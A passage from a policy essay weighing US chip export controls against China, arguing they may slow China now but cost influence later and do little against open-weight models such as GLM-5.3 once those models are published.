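The argument about chips is stronger. Every restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy Chinese chips, which pays for better ones. Kemp's history of the centrifuge suggests that supply controls become less effective as other countries' engineers improve. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because China can't quickly expand its chip production, but it is much less certain about the longer run. The controls may therefore slow China now but leave the United States with less influence later.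 Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the next few years matter compared with the ones after, and people who expect very powerful AI soon will tend to accept it.

Chip controls also do not restrict access to weights that anyone can already download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so controls have to apply before then. GLM-5.3 fits on one large server, far below the threshold of the November rule, and a user can rent such a server for a few hours almost anywhere.

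The United States could instead restrict what its own companies publish, but the strongest open models are Chinese. Another article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. The control on weights that BIS removed in November would not have helped, because it covered only closed models.

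Chip controls can still slow proliferation by delaying the next open model. If the chip shortage delays GLM-5.5 by three months, and no other developer releases an equally good model in the meantime, defenders get three more months before anyone can download it.
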